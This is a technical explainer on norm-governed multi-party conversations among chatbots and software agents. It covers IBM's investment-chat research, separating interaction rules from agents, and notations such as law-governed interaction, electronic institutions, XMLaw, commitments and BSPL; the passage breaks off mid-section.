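# Norm-governed conversation among software agents: separate interaction rules and the services that enforce them

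## What is a norm-governed conversation, and why keep its rules outside the agents?

A norm-governed conversation is an exchange of messages under explicit rules, called *interaction norms*, that determine who may speak, who must answer and what nobody may say. The participants, called agents, are programs, or people taking part through programs, that decide for themselves which messages to send. Designers can build the norms into each agent, or write them separately and have a *governance service* outside the agents check every message against them.

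The idea of keeping interaction rules outside the agents is older than chatbots. Naftaly Minsky, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, published his first ideas about "laws" for software components in 1987. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, developed the approach further. From 2016, a group at IBM Research in Brazil worked on chats in which people and several chatbots write to each other in ordinary language. The need for rules is easy to see in such chats.

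### An investment chat with three bots

*A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Party Conversational Systems* (De Bayser, Cavalin and colleagues, 2017) describes a chat that begins with a woman and an adviser bot. She would like to invest in dollars, and the bot asks how much and for how long. She is unsure, so she brings her husband into the chat, and they settle on R$35,000 for two years. The adviser writes nothing while they decide. It then invites two expert bots and asks both to simulate the return. The savings expert estimates R$38,000, and the expert on certificates of deposit (fixed-rate deposits with a bank) estimates R$38,600. The adviser thanks them and says the certificate looks better. The husband proposes the certificate and his wife agrees. Of the three bots, only the certificate expert then tells them where to click to start.

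Much of this depends on bots keeping quiet. The adviser lets four messages pass while the couple confer, which most chatbots of the time could not do. De Bayser and colleagues call those chatbots *dyadic* because they are built for a conversation between two parties. A dyadic bot tries to reply to every utterance (a single contribution to the conversation) that it receives. In the couple's chat, a dyadic adviser would answer the question that the wife meant for her husband. The problem would get worse once the experts joined, because each bot's reply is itself an utterance that the other two bots receive. One message from the husband would draw three replies, those three would draw six, and the six would draw twelve, with nothing in the bots' design to end the exchange.

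Bots that reply only to people still disrupt a conversation when they answer out of turn. De Bayser, Guerra and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Solution to Learn Turn-Taking in Multi-Party Service-based Chat Groups*, simulated this with 6,138 written dialogues about travel, relabelled so that separate bots handled hotels, trains, taxis and so on. They added answers from the bots that should have stayed silent alongside each correct answer, which increased the average dialogue from 16 utterances to 56.

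The simple fix of having each bot reply only when someone mentions its name would fail twice in the couple's chat, because nobody names the adviser when the husband confirms the sum, and nobody names the certificate expert at the end.

People usually take turns in conversation without much thought. Linguists have extensively studied *turn-taking*, the way participants settle who speaks next, and a central finding is that the last utterance often makes clear whose turn it is. In a text chat, posting a message ends the turn, so participants only have to work out who, if anyone, the sender has selected to go next. When the software doesn't settle this, users do it themselves. Chaves and Gerosa (2018), in *Single or Multiple Conversational Agents*, found that people chatting with several bots reported more confusion than people chatting with one, and adopted their own strategies for organising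 turns.

The experts can also be hidden behind a single assistant. Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Different but Equal* with an investment chat called *finch*, and users reached their goals equally well whether they saw four bots or one. The single adviser was only a new user interface over the same four bots, with identical utterances, so the developers still had to coordinate the bots even though users no longer saw it happen.

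### What a norm refers to

A norm must identify the utterances and participants it applies to. For utterances, many systems use the *speech act*, meaning what an utterance does, such as asking, informing, promising or refusing. The wording of an utterance is a poor guide to its speech act. When the adviser writes "Experts, can you simulate the return", the message is worded as a question about ability but works as a request for a figure. In their 2017 paper, De Bayser and colleagues list thirteen general speech acts adapted from a standard for agent communication, and add special ones for investment, such as a query that calls for a calculation.

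Norms refer to participants by *role*, a position in the conversation such as user, mediator or expert, regardless of who fills it. A rule about experts applies to both the savings bot and the certificate bot, and would apply to a treasury-bond bot as soon as it joined.

The norms themselves come in three kinds, and the couple's chat has a natural example of each:

- An **obligation** requires a participant to send an utterance. When the mediator asks the experts for a simulation, each expert must answer.
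- A **permission** allows a participant to send one. The husband may propose the certificate although nobody has asked him anything.
- A **prohibition** forbids it. While husband and wife are addressing each other, no bot may write.

These definitions follow those of de Bayser and colleagues (2020), except that their prohibition also covers utterances that are merely "not expected in that turn". That is weaker than a ban, so a designer would want to know whether a given rule forbids an utterance or only marks it as unexpected.

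### Four questions about any utterance

The 2017 paper divides the problem of replying in a group into four questions: what the utterance is about, who should reply, how to build the reply, and when to send it. The table applies them to the adviser's request to the two experts.

| Question | Answer in the investment chat | Can a norm settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | A simulation of R$35,000 over two years | No; the norm needs this answer before it can apply |
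| Who should reply? | Both experts and nobody else | Yes |
| How is the reply built? | Each expert uses the formula for its own product | Hardly; a norm can limit the kind of utterance, not do the sum |
| When should it be sent? | After the request, before the adviser compares results | Yes |

"When" can mean a deadline (two minutes, ten minutes, a day) or a place in the order, such as after another participant has spoken. In the IBM architecture, each bot answered all four questions for itself, but the *hub*, the component that passes messages to the group, could enforce the answers to "who" and "when".

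A sound norm can still fail if the software misidentifies the utterance it applies to. A norm that obliges experts to answer requests for a simulation has no effect if the software classifies the request as small talk. Recognising the speech act and topic of a natural-language utterance is a separate problem, and errors in doing so affect every norm that mentions either.

### Two separations

The group built a working version of the investment chat, called CognIA, in which the rules are not yet separate from the agents. The 2017 paper lists eighteen rules, each with a trigger, preconditions and a behaviour. Under one of them, if a user asks about savings or certificates and the experts are present, the adviser waits for a while and the relevant expert handles the message; an expert that does not understand stays silent. De Bayser and colleagues point out that the obligations and prohibitions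 are only implied by the behaviour. The rule about who answers is therefore split between the adviser's waiting time and the experts' silence, and a developer who wants to change it has to find both.

A developer can separate the rules of a conversation from the agents, and also from the program that enforces them. The first separation leaves the agents with their expertise (formulas, definitions, wording) and puts the rules somewhere outside them, but it does not ensure the second. For example, a developer could program the hub with the fixed rule that savings questions go to the savings bot. No agent would contain the rule, but changing it would still mean reprogramming the hub. With both separations, the norms are a document in some notation, and the governance service is a general program that reads the document and applies it.

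*Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems* (Minsky, 2007) connects this with an old principle of computing, the separation of policy from mechanism. In an early example from agent research, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built AMELI to run "electronic institutions", environments in which agents interact under explicit rules. AMELI stands between the agents, enforces the institution's rules, and can interpret any institution's specification.

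The IBM group moved towards the same design in steps. Gatti de Bayser, Braz and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Coordinated Multi-chatbots Using Natural Dialogues By Means Of Knowledge Base*, a patent application filed in July 2016, describe a mediator chatbot that takes part in the chat and can make sure the other bots send only allowed messages. The 2017 paper moves enforcement to the hub, and its closing section describes work in progress on a way to specify norms separately and a governance service to enforce them. *Specifying and Implementing Multi-Party Conversation Rules with Finite-State-Automata* (De Bayser, Guerra and colleagues, 2018), presented at a workshop in February 2018, sets out a notation for the rules. That year Ravel, the platform that ran the *finch* chat, added a service beside the hub to interpret the notation. From 2019 the group also trained models to predict the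 next speaker, and in 2020 it combined these with the written rules.

### The case for keeping rules outside

The oldest argument for keeping the rules outside the agents is that an agent's builder may not want to follow them. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, describe software systems becoming conglomerates whose parts come from different organisations "with little, if any, knowledge of each other". Such a system is *open*, meaning that different parties build its agents and the agents may join or leave. Suppose the savings expert belongs to one bank and the certificate expert to a competitor. Neither bank can edit the other's agent, and each would gain if its own agent spoke first and most often. A rule inside the agents then works only if every builder is willing to follow it. A service that controls the messages can enforce the rule without any access to the agents.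 Minsky (2014), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, stresses that the control he proposes is "oblivious of the code" of the components it governs.

Maintenance is another reason to keep the rules outside the agents, even when a single team writes everything. In a doctoral thesis on a language for specifying communication flows, Peharda argues that coding the flows into each agent separately leads to redundant and unstable code that is harder to read and extend. CognIA has a small instance of this risk. Under its list of norms, all chatbots reply when a user says thank you, but in the scripted dialogue that the team used to test the system, only the mediator should reply, although both experts have joined by then. Either rule would be reasonable, but when the list only describes the software and the software doesn't run it, the two can differ, and an auditor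 who reads only the list may learn the wrong rule.

Separating the rules from the mechanism that enforces them makes the mechanism reusable. The governance service that handled turn-taking for Brazilian savers in *finch* later handled it for simulated travellers, with new rules and the same kind of interpreter. Esteva and colleagues claim the same advantage for AMELI, which they call domain-independent.

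### The costs

A governance service is one more component to trust. It reads everything the couple write about their money, and if it can block messages, it may block some that it should let through. If a single server does all the checking, the conversation stops when that server fails, which is one reason Minsky spreads control over many places.

The harder problem is that rules written in advance miss context. In the investment chat, the husband answers his wife's first question with "for 2 years", and the adviser should stay silent. He answers her second with "yes", and the adviser should now speak, because the couple have agreed on both the sum and the period. The sender, the addressee and the speech act are the same in both cases, so a rule can distinguish them only by keeping track of what the couple have decided so far.

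Real transcripts contain such gaps. The *finch* experts answered when a user addressed them or raised their topic. When one user asked which investment had more risk, a question relevant to all three experts but not directed at any of them, the mediator explained how to address an expert by name. In the travel chats of 2020, most of the remaining errors involved the coordinating bot. De Bayser and colleagues could not write a rule for when it should step in. They thought they would need at least two more classifiers, one for messages with several topics and one for speech acts.

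The number of rules can also grow with the number of bots. The basic set for the travel chats had six norms, and requiring bots to reply when the system expects them to took six more, one for each service bot. De Bayser, Cavalin and colleagues (2019) had already noted in *Learning Multi-Party Turn-Taking Models from Dialogue Logs* that rule-based systems tend to scale badly, especially because language changes quickly.

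An agent that carries its own rules can take better account of context. This matters more now that many agents run on language models, whose builders can write "reply only when the message concerns you" in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. A capable model may well infer that the husband's "yes" settles the matter. But the instruction applies only to the agent that has it, and only as far as the model complies, so it does not constrain the competitor's bot. A builder can also use both methods, putting the rules in an agent's prompt and having a service check what the agent sends.

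The usefulness of a separate service therefore depends on the conversation. CognIA had three bots from one team, and its developers considered its norms too few to need checking for conflicts. Rules inside the bots worked well enough there. When bots from two rival banks share a conversation, the rules have to be kept somewhere neither bank controls.

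## How are the rules of a conversation written down?

Rules kept outside the agents must be in a form that a program can read. The simplest rule pairs a condition with a consequence, such as "if a message of this kind arrives, do that." But the right consequence often depends on earlier messages, as with the husband's two answers in the investment chat. A notation therefore also needs a way to store what has happened so far. The main notations differ most in how they do this. Some store facts about each participant, others a position in a script, and others the norms currently in force.

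### A law that maps events to rulings

In law-governed interaction, which Minsky and Ungureanu set out in 2000, a law is a function that takes an event at an agent, such as the sending or arrival of a message, and that agent's *control state*, a collection of terms such as `role(regulator)` or `budget(5)`. The function returns a *ruling*, which is a list of operations to carry out. If the ruling is empty, the event has no effect, so a message being sent or arriving is not delivered.

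An agent cannot directly access its own control state. Only rulings change it, by adding, removing or replacing terms, or by raising or lowering the numbers in them. Other operations forward a message, deliver it, or start or cancel obligations.

Minsky and Ungureanu's running example is a five-rule policy for a database with many clients. To keep any client from overloading the database, each query uses one unit of the client's budget. If the client's control state shows a budget above zero when it sends a query, the ruling lowers the budget by one and forwards the query; otherwise the ruling is empty. A client can also give budget to a colleague by sending a transfer request. The law deducts the amount from the sender's budget and replaces the request in transit with a different message, which raises the colleague's budget when it arrives.

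The rules are in a restricted form of Prolog, a logic programming language. For the investment chat, a rule that gives experts two minutes to answer would look roughly like this:

```
arrived(X, request(simulation), Y) :- role(expert)@CS,
    do(imposeObligation(answer, 120)),
    do(deliver).
```

The part before `:-` is the event, which is the arrival of a simulation request at agent Y. The term `role(expert)@CS` checks that Y's control state lists Y as an expert. The two `do` lines are the ruling. They start an obligation called `answer`, due in 120 seconds, and deliver the request. A second rule would cancel the obligation when the expert sends its figure, and a third would determine what happens if the time runs out.

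A ruling can depend only on the event and on the control state of the agent where it occurs, and it can order operations only at that agent. The system therefore needs no central record, but some conversation rules are hard to enforce. One example is the rule that only one bot may answer a question. Each bot's control state can record that another bot's answer has arrived, and the law can then block any further answer. But if two bots answer within a few milliseconds of each other, both answers would get through, because neither answer has reached the other bot yet. The designer can prevent this by routing all messages through one coordinator, which Minsky and Ungureanu show is also possible under their laws.

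Minsky and Ungureanu concede that Prolog makes laws slower to apply and harder to reason about, and that whoever writes a law has to make sure the program always terminates. De Bayser and colleagues objected in 2017 that the approach deals in "low level information about communication issues" and cannot express social concepts. That is a little harsh, since a control state can hold any role or privilege that the law's writer defines. But the writer does have to define them, and the notation has no built-in prohibitions or conversation stages.

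### Scripts divided into scenes

In electronic institutions, the environments that AMELI was built to run, the designer starts by dividing the interaction into stages called *scenes*. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, describes each scene as a self-contained protocol with an initial and a final state. A market might have one scene for registration, one for trading and one for payment. Agents can wait for each other at the links between scenes before they move on.

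Within a scene, each edge connects two states and has a message pattern. The pattern specifies the kind of speech act, the sender and its role, the addressee and its role, the content and the time. The designer can leave any of these as a variable for the agents to fill in. In the trading scene, for example, state w2 has an edge for an offer from a seller to a buyer, with the price as a variable. The offer moves the scene to state w3, which has an edge for the buyer's acceptance.

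Representing a scene as a graph of states makes the order of messages easy to specify. An agent can accept an offer only after someone has made one, because the edge for accepting starts from a state that the scene reaches through an offer. To enforce the same order, a Minsky-style law would have to store a term for "offer made" and test for it.

A scene describes the whole conversation, and software can derive each participant's part from it. Researchers on communication protocols still favour this approach. *AMP*, a paper on automata as a basis for multiparty protocols, explains the trouble with deriving the whole conversation from the parts instead (*AMP* (2025)).

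Developers can program the participants first and then check how they behave together, but if messages can be delayed without limit, every non-trivial property of the joint behaviour is undecidable, even when each participant has finitely many states.

Scripts are worse at expressing rules that depend on events elsewhere. In an example from García-Camino and colleagues, the script needs an edge that lets buyers leave the payment scene, but a buyer who still owes money should not use it.

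### Norms on top of the script

XMLaw, a language from the Catholic University in Rio de Janeiro, handles such cases by attaching norms to the script. *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior* (Paes, Carvalho and colleagues, 2007) describes its parts. Maíra Gatti and Jean-Pierre Briot, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on IBM's 2017 architecture.

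An XMLaw scene contains a protocol of states and transitions, as before, along with norms, clocks and constraints. A norm belongs to a role and lists the events that activate and deactivate it. A clock produces an event after a set period. Constraints are tests that a message or norm must pass, and actions are pieces of code that run when an event occurs. Events connect all these parts, since firing a transition or activating a norm also produces an event.

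Paes and colleagues use a trading competition in which assemblers ask suppliers for quotations, up to a daily maximum. The rule consists of a permission with these parts:

- The start of the negotiation scene activates it, and placing an order deactivates it.
- A constraint checks that the assembler is still under the maximum.
- One action adds to a counter whenever the assembler requests a quotation.
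- Another action sets the counter back to zero when the clock signals the next day.

The permission takes effect through the protocol. Carvalho, Lucena and colleagues explain in *Refinement Operators to Facilitate the Reuse of Interaction Laws* that a designer can specify which norms must be active or inactive before a transition fires. The transition for requesting a quotation needs an active permission. A designer could keep the buyer in the payment scene in the same way, by requiring that no payment obligation is active before the transition for leaving fires.

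Constraints and actions are Java classes, so they can test or do almost anything. But someone reading the law sees a class name such as `CounterLimit` and has to open the Java code to find the limit.

García-Camino and colleagues put more of the rule in plain view. They keep a database of facts, the *institutional state*, which holds every utterance so far, all current obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and facts such as a buyer's credit. An *institutional rule* has a left side that describes facts to look for and a right side that lists changes to make. Without the agents' names and roles, their rule for a sale is:

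```
offer(Item, Price) made at T1, in state w2 of trading
and buy(Item, Price) said at T2, in state w3 of trading
and T2 > T1
  =>  add: obligation to pay(Price) at T3, in state w4 of payment
      add: T3 > T2
```

When a seller offers a car for 1,200 and a buyer accepts, the rule matches both utterances, fills in the price and adds an obligation to pay 1,200. In the sample database, the buyer is also prohibited from asking to leave the payment scene. Another rule could remove that prohibition once the database contains the payment.

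### From a table of behaviour to a rule language

These notations assume formal messages with an explicit speech act and content. IBM's chats were in ordinary Portuguese or English, and the first set of rules was similarly informal. In one row of CognIA's table of rules, the trigger is any utterance, the precondition is that the utterance asks for a calculation without giving the sum or the period, and the behaviour is that the adviser asks for the missing information.

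Read as a norm, this row obliges the adviser to ask. It presumably also prohibits the experts from answering yet, but the table doesn't include that prohibition. De Bayser and colleagues left such norms implicit because they aimed to test the architecture rather than improve how norms are specified.

Their next notation, the *conversation-rule language* of 2018, makes the norms explicit. The governance service interprets the rules as a *finite-state automaton*, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when events occur. Here the events are messages, each of which can change the state of the conversation, the set of active norms, or both.

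A rule can assign a norm to a role or use a variable. `$sender` is whoever sent the current message, `$last_sender` is whoever sent the one before, and `$receivers` are the agents that the current message mentions. The previous sender matters in the *finch* investment chat because, according to Pinhanez and colleagues, the bot that spoke last answers the user's next utterance by default. When the user writes, that bot is normally `$last_sender`. But the mediator always handles requests for a simulation, and an expert answers when the user names it or raises its topic.

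In 2020, de Bayser and colleagues published seven rules for the travel chats. The four CR-A rules form the basic set, and the CR-B rules extend it.

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CR-A1 | After any utterance | The user may reply |
| CR-A2 | The utterance mentions a participant | That participant must reply, and the others may not |
| CR-A3 | A bot writes without a mention | No bot may write next, including the sender |
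| CR-A4 | The user writes without a mention | After one reply, no other bot may reply |
| CR-B1 | As CR-A4, and the system expects some participant to reply | A bot acting as sender may not write; after one reply, no other bot may reply |
| CR-B2 | The system expects the user to reply | The user must reply, and the others may not |
| CR-B3 | The system expects a particular bot to reply | That bot must reply, and the others may not |

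The wording of CR-B1 is puzzling because the rule prohibits a sender "with bot role", but the utterance comes from the user. The phrase probably refers to a bot that tries to reply when the system expects a reply from someone else.

CR-A4 limits the number of replies but doesn't choose who replies, so if the user asks for a train and the taxi bot is quickest, the taxi bot takes the turn. The CR-B rules address this by using trained models, which are outside the notation, to predict the next speaker. CR-B2 can oblige the user only weakly, because no service can force a person to reply.

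### One mention, traced through the automaton

The 2020 paper gives the rules in words and does not draw the automaton. The states in the following trace are therefore a reconstruction from the wording of the CR-A rules. Three are enough:

- **Closed:** a bot has just written without a mention, so only the user may write.
- **Addressed:** the last message mentioned someone, who must now reply.
- **Open:** the user has written without a mention, and no bot has replied yet.

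Suppose the train bot has just given a departure time, which closes the conversation. The user then asks the hotel bot, by name, for a room.

| Message | State before | What the rules do | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the hotel bot for a room | Closed | CR-A1 permits the message. `$sender` is the user, `$last_sender` the train bot and `$receivers` the hotel bot. CR-A2 obliges the hotel bot to reply and prohibits the other bots | Addressed |
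| The taxi bot tries to offer a taxi | Addressed | The prohibition from CR-A2 applies, so the attempt changes nothing | Addressed |
| The hotel bot offers a room, without a mention | Addressed | The message fulfils the obligation. CR-A3 then prohibits all bots from writing | Closed |
| The user asks how to get there, without a mention | Closed | CR-A1 permits the message. CR-A4 leaves the bots free until one replies | Open |
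| The taxi bot offers a taxi | Open | This is the first reply, so it passes. CR-A3 and CR-A4 prohibit any more from bots | Closed |

The trace assumes that the user's permission under CR-A1 outweighs the ban on "other participants" in CR-A2, a conflict that the wording leaves open.

The reconstruction fits the six norms and three transitions that De Bayser and colleagues report for this set. CR-A1 gives one norm, CR-A2 an obligation and a prohibition, CR-A3 a prohibition for the sender and another for the remaining bots, and CR-A4 one prohibition. Each of the three kinds of message (with a mention, from a bot without a mention, and from the user without a mention) would need a transition.

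### How a norm begins and ends

An event, such as the mention of the hotel bot, activates an obligation. The obligation stays pending until the participant fulfils it by sending the required utterance or violates it by missing the deadline. It can also expire if the reason for it no longer holds, for instance because the user withdraws the question.

An agent violates a prohibition by sending the forbidden utterance. If the service blocks the message, the agent has only attempted a violation. No single act fulfils a prohibition, which holds until some event ends it. An agent cannot violate a permission it holds; it can use the permission or let it expire.

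Silence can violate an obligation only if there is a deadline. The CR rules set none, so if the hotel bot crashes after the user mentions it, its obligation stays pending, the other bots stay silent, and the conversation stalls until the user writes something else. CognIA's table is cruder but covers this case. If an expert does not reply "after a while", the adviser tells the user that it didn't understand.

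Minsky and Ungureanu use obligations to extend the database law so that clients cannot hoard budget. For example, when a client receives five units, the law starts an obligation that falls due ten seconds later. If the client sends a query after four seconds, the law lowers the budget to four, cancels the obligation and starts a new one, due at fourteen seconds. If the client sends no further query by then, the law sets its budget to zero as a sanction and returns the four units to the regulator, the agent that hands out budget.

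The notation does not record which act would fulfil an obligation, so the rule writer has to put the cancelling operation into the rule for that act. This is easy to get wrong, because the operation cancels every pending obligation of the same type. If an expert had to answer two questions, answering one would cancel both obligations, unless the rule writer had made the question part of the type.

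Small laws can also have effects that may be unintended. In the published database law, the rule that starts the ten-second obligation applies to any agent that receives budget, including the regulator. Budget that returns to the regulator therefore starts another obligation, whose sanction sends the budget from the regulator to itself every ten seconds. The loop is harmless but hard to spot, even in a law of six rules.

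The notations handle deadlines quite differently. This is how each could express the rule that an expert must answer the adviser within two minutes:

| Notation | The two-minute rule |
|---|---|
| Law-governed interaction | The request starts an obligation due in 120 seconds, the answer cancels it, and a separate rule contains the sanction |
| XMLaw | The request activates an obligation and a clock, the answer deactivates both, and the clock's event triggers an action |
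| Institutional rules | A rule adds the obligation with a constraint that its time is less than 120 seconds after the request |
| CognIA's table | A precondition for the adviser's next step is that the expert has not replied "after a while" |
| Conversation-rule language | A rule can oblige `$receivers` to reply, but the published CR rules set no time limit |

Institutional rules make it hard to detect that the two minutes have passed. The rules react to facts in the database, and no fact is added when an agent stays silent, so some component would have to keep the current time there. To extend a deadline, a rule would have to delete the obligation and create a new one, because rules can add constraints on time but not remove them.

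In XMLaw, a norm can also be active but not valid. For example, an assembler that has used up its daily requests still has its permission, but the constraint on the counter fails, so the assembler cannot use the permission until the next day.

### What the notations can and cannot express

A missing rule blocks messages in some notations and allows them in others. In a scene, a message with no edge has no place in the protocol, and under a Minsky-style law, an event that no rule covers gets an empty ruling. If the designer forgets a case in either notation, participants fall silent. The CR-A rules never explicitly permit a bot to send the first reply to an unaddressed question, but bots do reply, so whatever the rules do not prohibit must be allowed. A forgotten case there leads to too many messages. Extra messages are probably the better failure in a chat about savings, because users can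 see them, but silence is safer for payments.

Automata are poorly suited to conversations in which several things happen at once. Suppose the adviser asks three experts for a figure and must wait for all three, in any order. An automaton with no other memory needs a separate state for each combination of experts who have answered, so three experts require eight states and ten require 1,024. *Modeling agent conversations with colored petri nets* (1999) criticizes finite-state machines, then the usual model for agent conversations, for handling concurrency poorly, and proposes Petri nets instead. A Petri net can mark several positions at the same time, so each expert can have its own marker. In a "coloured" Petri net, the markers also carry data.

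The conversation-rule language has a partial remedy because it stores active norms as well as a state. Three pending obligations could record which experts still have to answer, but the CR rules do not use this feature. Once the first expert has replied without a mention, CR-A3 prohibits the other two from writing.

The husband's "yes" is also difficult to handle in the same language because its variables reach back only one message and identify senders rather than content. A database of institutional facts or a control state could hold the agreed sum and period directly. CognIA also saved them as context, and some of its preconditions test whether both are known. In this respect, the informal table could express more than the language that replaced it. De Bayser and colleagues list better handling of dialogue context as future work.

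All these notations govern the agents' messages, not their reasoning. A law can require an expert to answer, but not to calculate carefully. Minsky and Ungureanu see a law as a constraint on a conversation rather than a full plan for it. They advise putting a requirement into the law if it is critical and several agents could violate it, and leaving the rest to the agents. The database law, for example, protects the total budget but lets clients decide when and with whom to share their budget.

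The rules can cover more than turns. *Conversational Norms for Human-Robot Dialogues* (2021) uses formal grammars in which all participants rewrite a shared string, and converts maxims of good conversation into measurable conditions. It measures brevity by the number of words in a turn, and relevance by topic modelling, a statistical way of finding what a text is about. A word limit is easy to check, but a short answer can still be a bad one. Rules about the commitments a message creates for its sender need another kind of notation.

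### How the number of rules grows

CR-A2 and CR-B3 have almost the same effect, requiring one participant to reply and forbidding the others to, but CR-B3 is much larger. CR-A2 works for any number of bots because `$receivers` stands for whichever bot the message mentions. De Bayser and colleagues report that CR-B3 needs a separate norm and transition for each of the six service bots. This triples the transitions of the basic set from three to nine, not counting any that CR-B1 and CR-B2 add.

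The likely reason is that the language has no variable for the participant whom the system expects to reply. With an `$expected` variable, one norm and one transition might cover all six bots. Without it, a designer who adds a museum bot has to write another of each. This growth is only linear, and six more norms are manageable. Rules about which bot may follow which would be a greater burden, since six bots would need thirty of them.

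Near-copies are a problem in XMLaw too. Carvalho and colleagues show the laws of two communities that restrict messages from outsiders. The laws are practically identical apart from some names and the class that performs one check, but the designer has to copy and edit the whole law, then make any later correction in both versions. Carvalho and colleagues therefore let a designer mark a law as *abstract*, with gaps for others to fill. Designers can then use two further operators, *completes* and *extends*, to build a specific law from the general one.

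Such operators save copying when the new case resembles the old one, but they help less when a new domain needs different rules. *Learning Multi-Party Turn-Taking Models from Dialogue Logs* describes this limitation in *finch*. Its rules worked for investments, but moving them to another subject depended heavily on expert knowledge.

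## Can the rules govern what messages mean instead of their order?

A script for a sale usually has edges for a quote, a payment and a delivery, in that order. A seller who ships first to a trusted regular customer breaks the script but harms nobody. If the seller takes the money and ships nothing, the scene stays in the state after payment, and the graph doesn't show that the seller owes the buyer anything.

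Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, finds procedural protocols over-specified, rigid and hard to maintain. Some of the sequences they fix are only convention. For example, customers pay before eating in a fast-food restaurant but after eating in a traditional one. García-Camino and colleagues have a rule that adds an obligation to pay after a purchase. It comes closer to expressing what the messages mean, but it still refers to numbered states of a script.

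Rules can instead define what each message means and let the order of messages follow from that. A governance service can use such rules only if it can check whether an agent has followed them. The first standards for agent messages did not make this possible.

### Beliefs that no outsider can check

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, defined each speech act by the sender's state of mind. Under the standard from FIPA (2002), agent *i* may *inform* agent *j* of a statement φ only if *i* believes φ, intends *j* to believe it too, and does not already believe that *j* has a view on it. The formal model has a precondition and an intended effect:

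```
precondition:     B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
intended effect:  B_j φ
```

`B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* either believes φ or believes not-φ, and `Uif_j φ` means that *j* is unsure but leans one way.

Suppose the savings expert bot in the investment chat informs the couple that R$35,000 will grow to R$38,000. To check whether the bot obeyed the standard, a governance service would have to determine whether the bot believes the figure, but the service has access only to the message. The bot may contain a formula and a few variables, none of which is obviously a belief. If a rival bank's bot inflated its figure, the bank could always claim that the bot had believed it.

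In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) required that "an independent observer" be able to determine whether an agent conforms. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) explained why the FIPA approach does not meet this requirement. Checking a message's syntax is trivial, but nobody knew how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) similarly considered definitions based on beliefs and intentions unsuitable for most multi-agent applications, because different parties build the agents and there is no uniform way to determine what they believe.

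The definition also excludes some useful messages. An adviser that wants to repeat the agreed sum before going on ("so, R$35,000 for two years") may not inform the couple of it, because it already believes they know it. A footnote in the standard also excludes agents with a reason to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, from its scope. This is a problem for negotiations between competitors.

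Wooldridge's 1999 paper proposes to fix this by replacing belief with knowledge, which it defines by the states a program can be in. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. A proof can then establish whether a program sends `inform` only when it knows the content. But the proof requires the program's code, which the rival bank would not hand over. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* also defines messages by how agents work internally, specifically agents written in the language AgentSpeak. That suits a team that writes all its agents in AgentSpeak, but not an open system.

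### Promises that anyone can track

Singh's alternative is to define a message by what it publicly commits its sender to. A *commitment* is a directed promise with four parts:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)
```

In Singh's course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025), Alice offers Bob jam for $12. Her quote creates the commitment C(Alice, Bob, paid $12, jam delivered), which means that Alice promises Bob the jam will be delivered if the $12 is paid. An observer who sees the quote, the payment and the delivery can work out the status of the promise without knowing what Alice believes or intends.

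A commitment moves through these states:

- **Created:** the debtor has made the promise, but the condition is not yet true.
- **Detached:** the condition has become true, so the debtor now owes the outcome unconditionally.
- **Discharged:** the outcome has happened.
- **Violated:** the debtor owed the outcome, and it can no longer happen in time.

If the condition can no longer become true, the commitment expires and nobody has done anything wrong.

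The slides work through a sale with deadlines, written in a language called Cupid. A seller's quote creates the commitment. The buyer detaches it by accepting and paying at least 90% of the price, both within four days of the quote. The seller then has four days to ship. Two purchases start identically, but the seller ships only the figs:

| Date | Event | Figs | Pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The seller quotes a price for each | Created | Created |
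| 2 June | The buyer accepts both and pays in full | Detached | Detached |
| 3 June | The seller ships the figs | Discharged | Detached |
| 7 June | The four days for shipping are over | Discharged | Violated |

One commitment can also refer to the state of another. A second commitment in the example, called *Compensation*, detaches when the seller violates the first, and gives the seller nine days to refund the price. The buyer of the pears should have the money back by 16 June. Software finds the state of each commitment by querying a database of past messages. The definition of the sale takes only a few lines, but the generated query for its violations alone is 413 lines long.

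Commitments leave the order open where order does not matter. Alice may deliver the jam before Bob pays, which discharges her commitment at once, but Bob owes her nothing under that commitment. If Alice wants to be sure of her $12, Bob has to make his own commitment, C(Bob, Alice, jam delivered, paid $12). A script that put payment first would have protected Alice automatically, so a designer who removes the fixed order has to state the commitments in both directions.

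Only the debtor can create a commitment. According to the slides, Alice should ignore a message from Bob saying that she owes him jam once he pays, which they label "Delusional!" Once Alice has made a commitment herself, Bob can release her from it or assign it to someone else. Alice can delegate it or cancel it, though she may be sanctioned for cancelling.

Cancelling causes trouble when messages take time to arrive. Suppose Alice cancels her offer just as Bob pays, and the two messages cross. Alice sees the offer, the cancellation and then the payment, while Bob sees the offer, the payment and then the cancellation. Each applies the definitions correctly to the messages in the order they saw them, yet Bob concludes that Alice owes him jam and Alice concludes that she doesn't. Singh calls this misalignment. The two are aligned if, whenever the creditor infers a commitment, the debtor infers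 it too, so it isn't misalignment if Alice thinks she owes jam that Bob doesn't expect. The proposed remedy restricts what each agent may conclude from its own messages. It also requires agents to tell creditors when a commitment has been discharged and debtors when one has been detached.

Rules about what messages mean do not entirely replace rules about sending them. Someone still has to specify which messages exist, what information they carry and when an agent may send them, or the parties will disagree about what has been promised.

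### Order that follows from information

The *Blindingly Simple Protocol Language*, or BSPL, which Singh introduced in the 2011 paper, specifies these things without listing any order. For each message, the designer marks every item of information, called a parameter, in one of three ways:

- `in`: the sender must already know its value.
- `out`: the sender must not know a value yet, and supplies one by sending the message.
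- `nil`: the sender must not know a value, and does not supply one.

At least one parameter is a *key*, such as an order number, which identifies which exchange the message belongs to. Within one exchange, each parameter can have only one value, and nobody can change it later.

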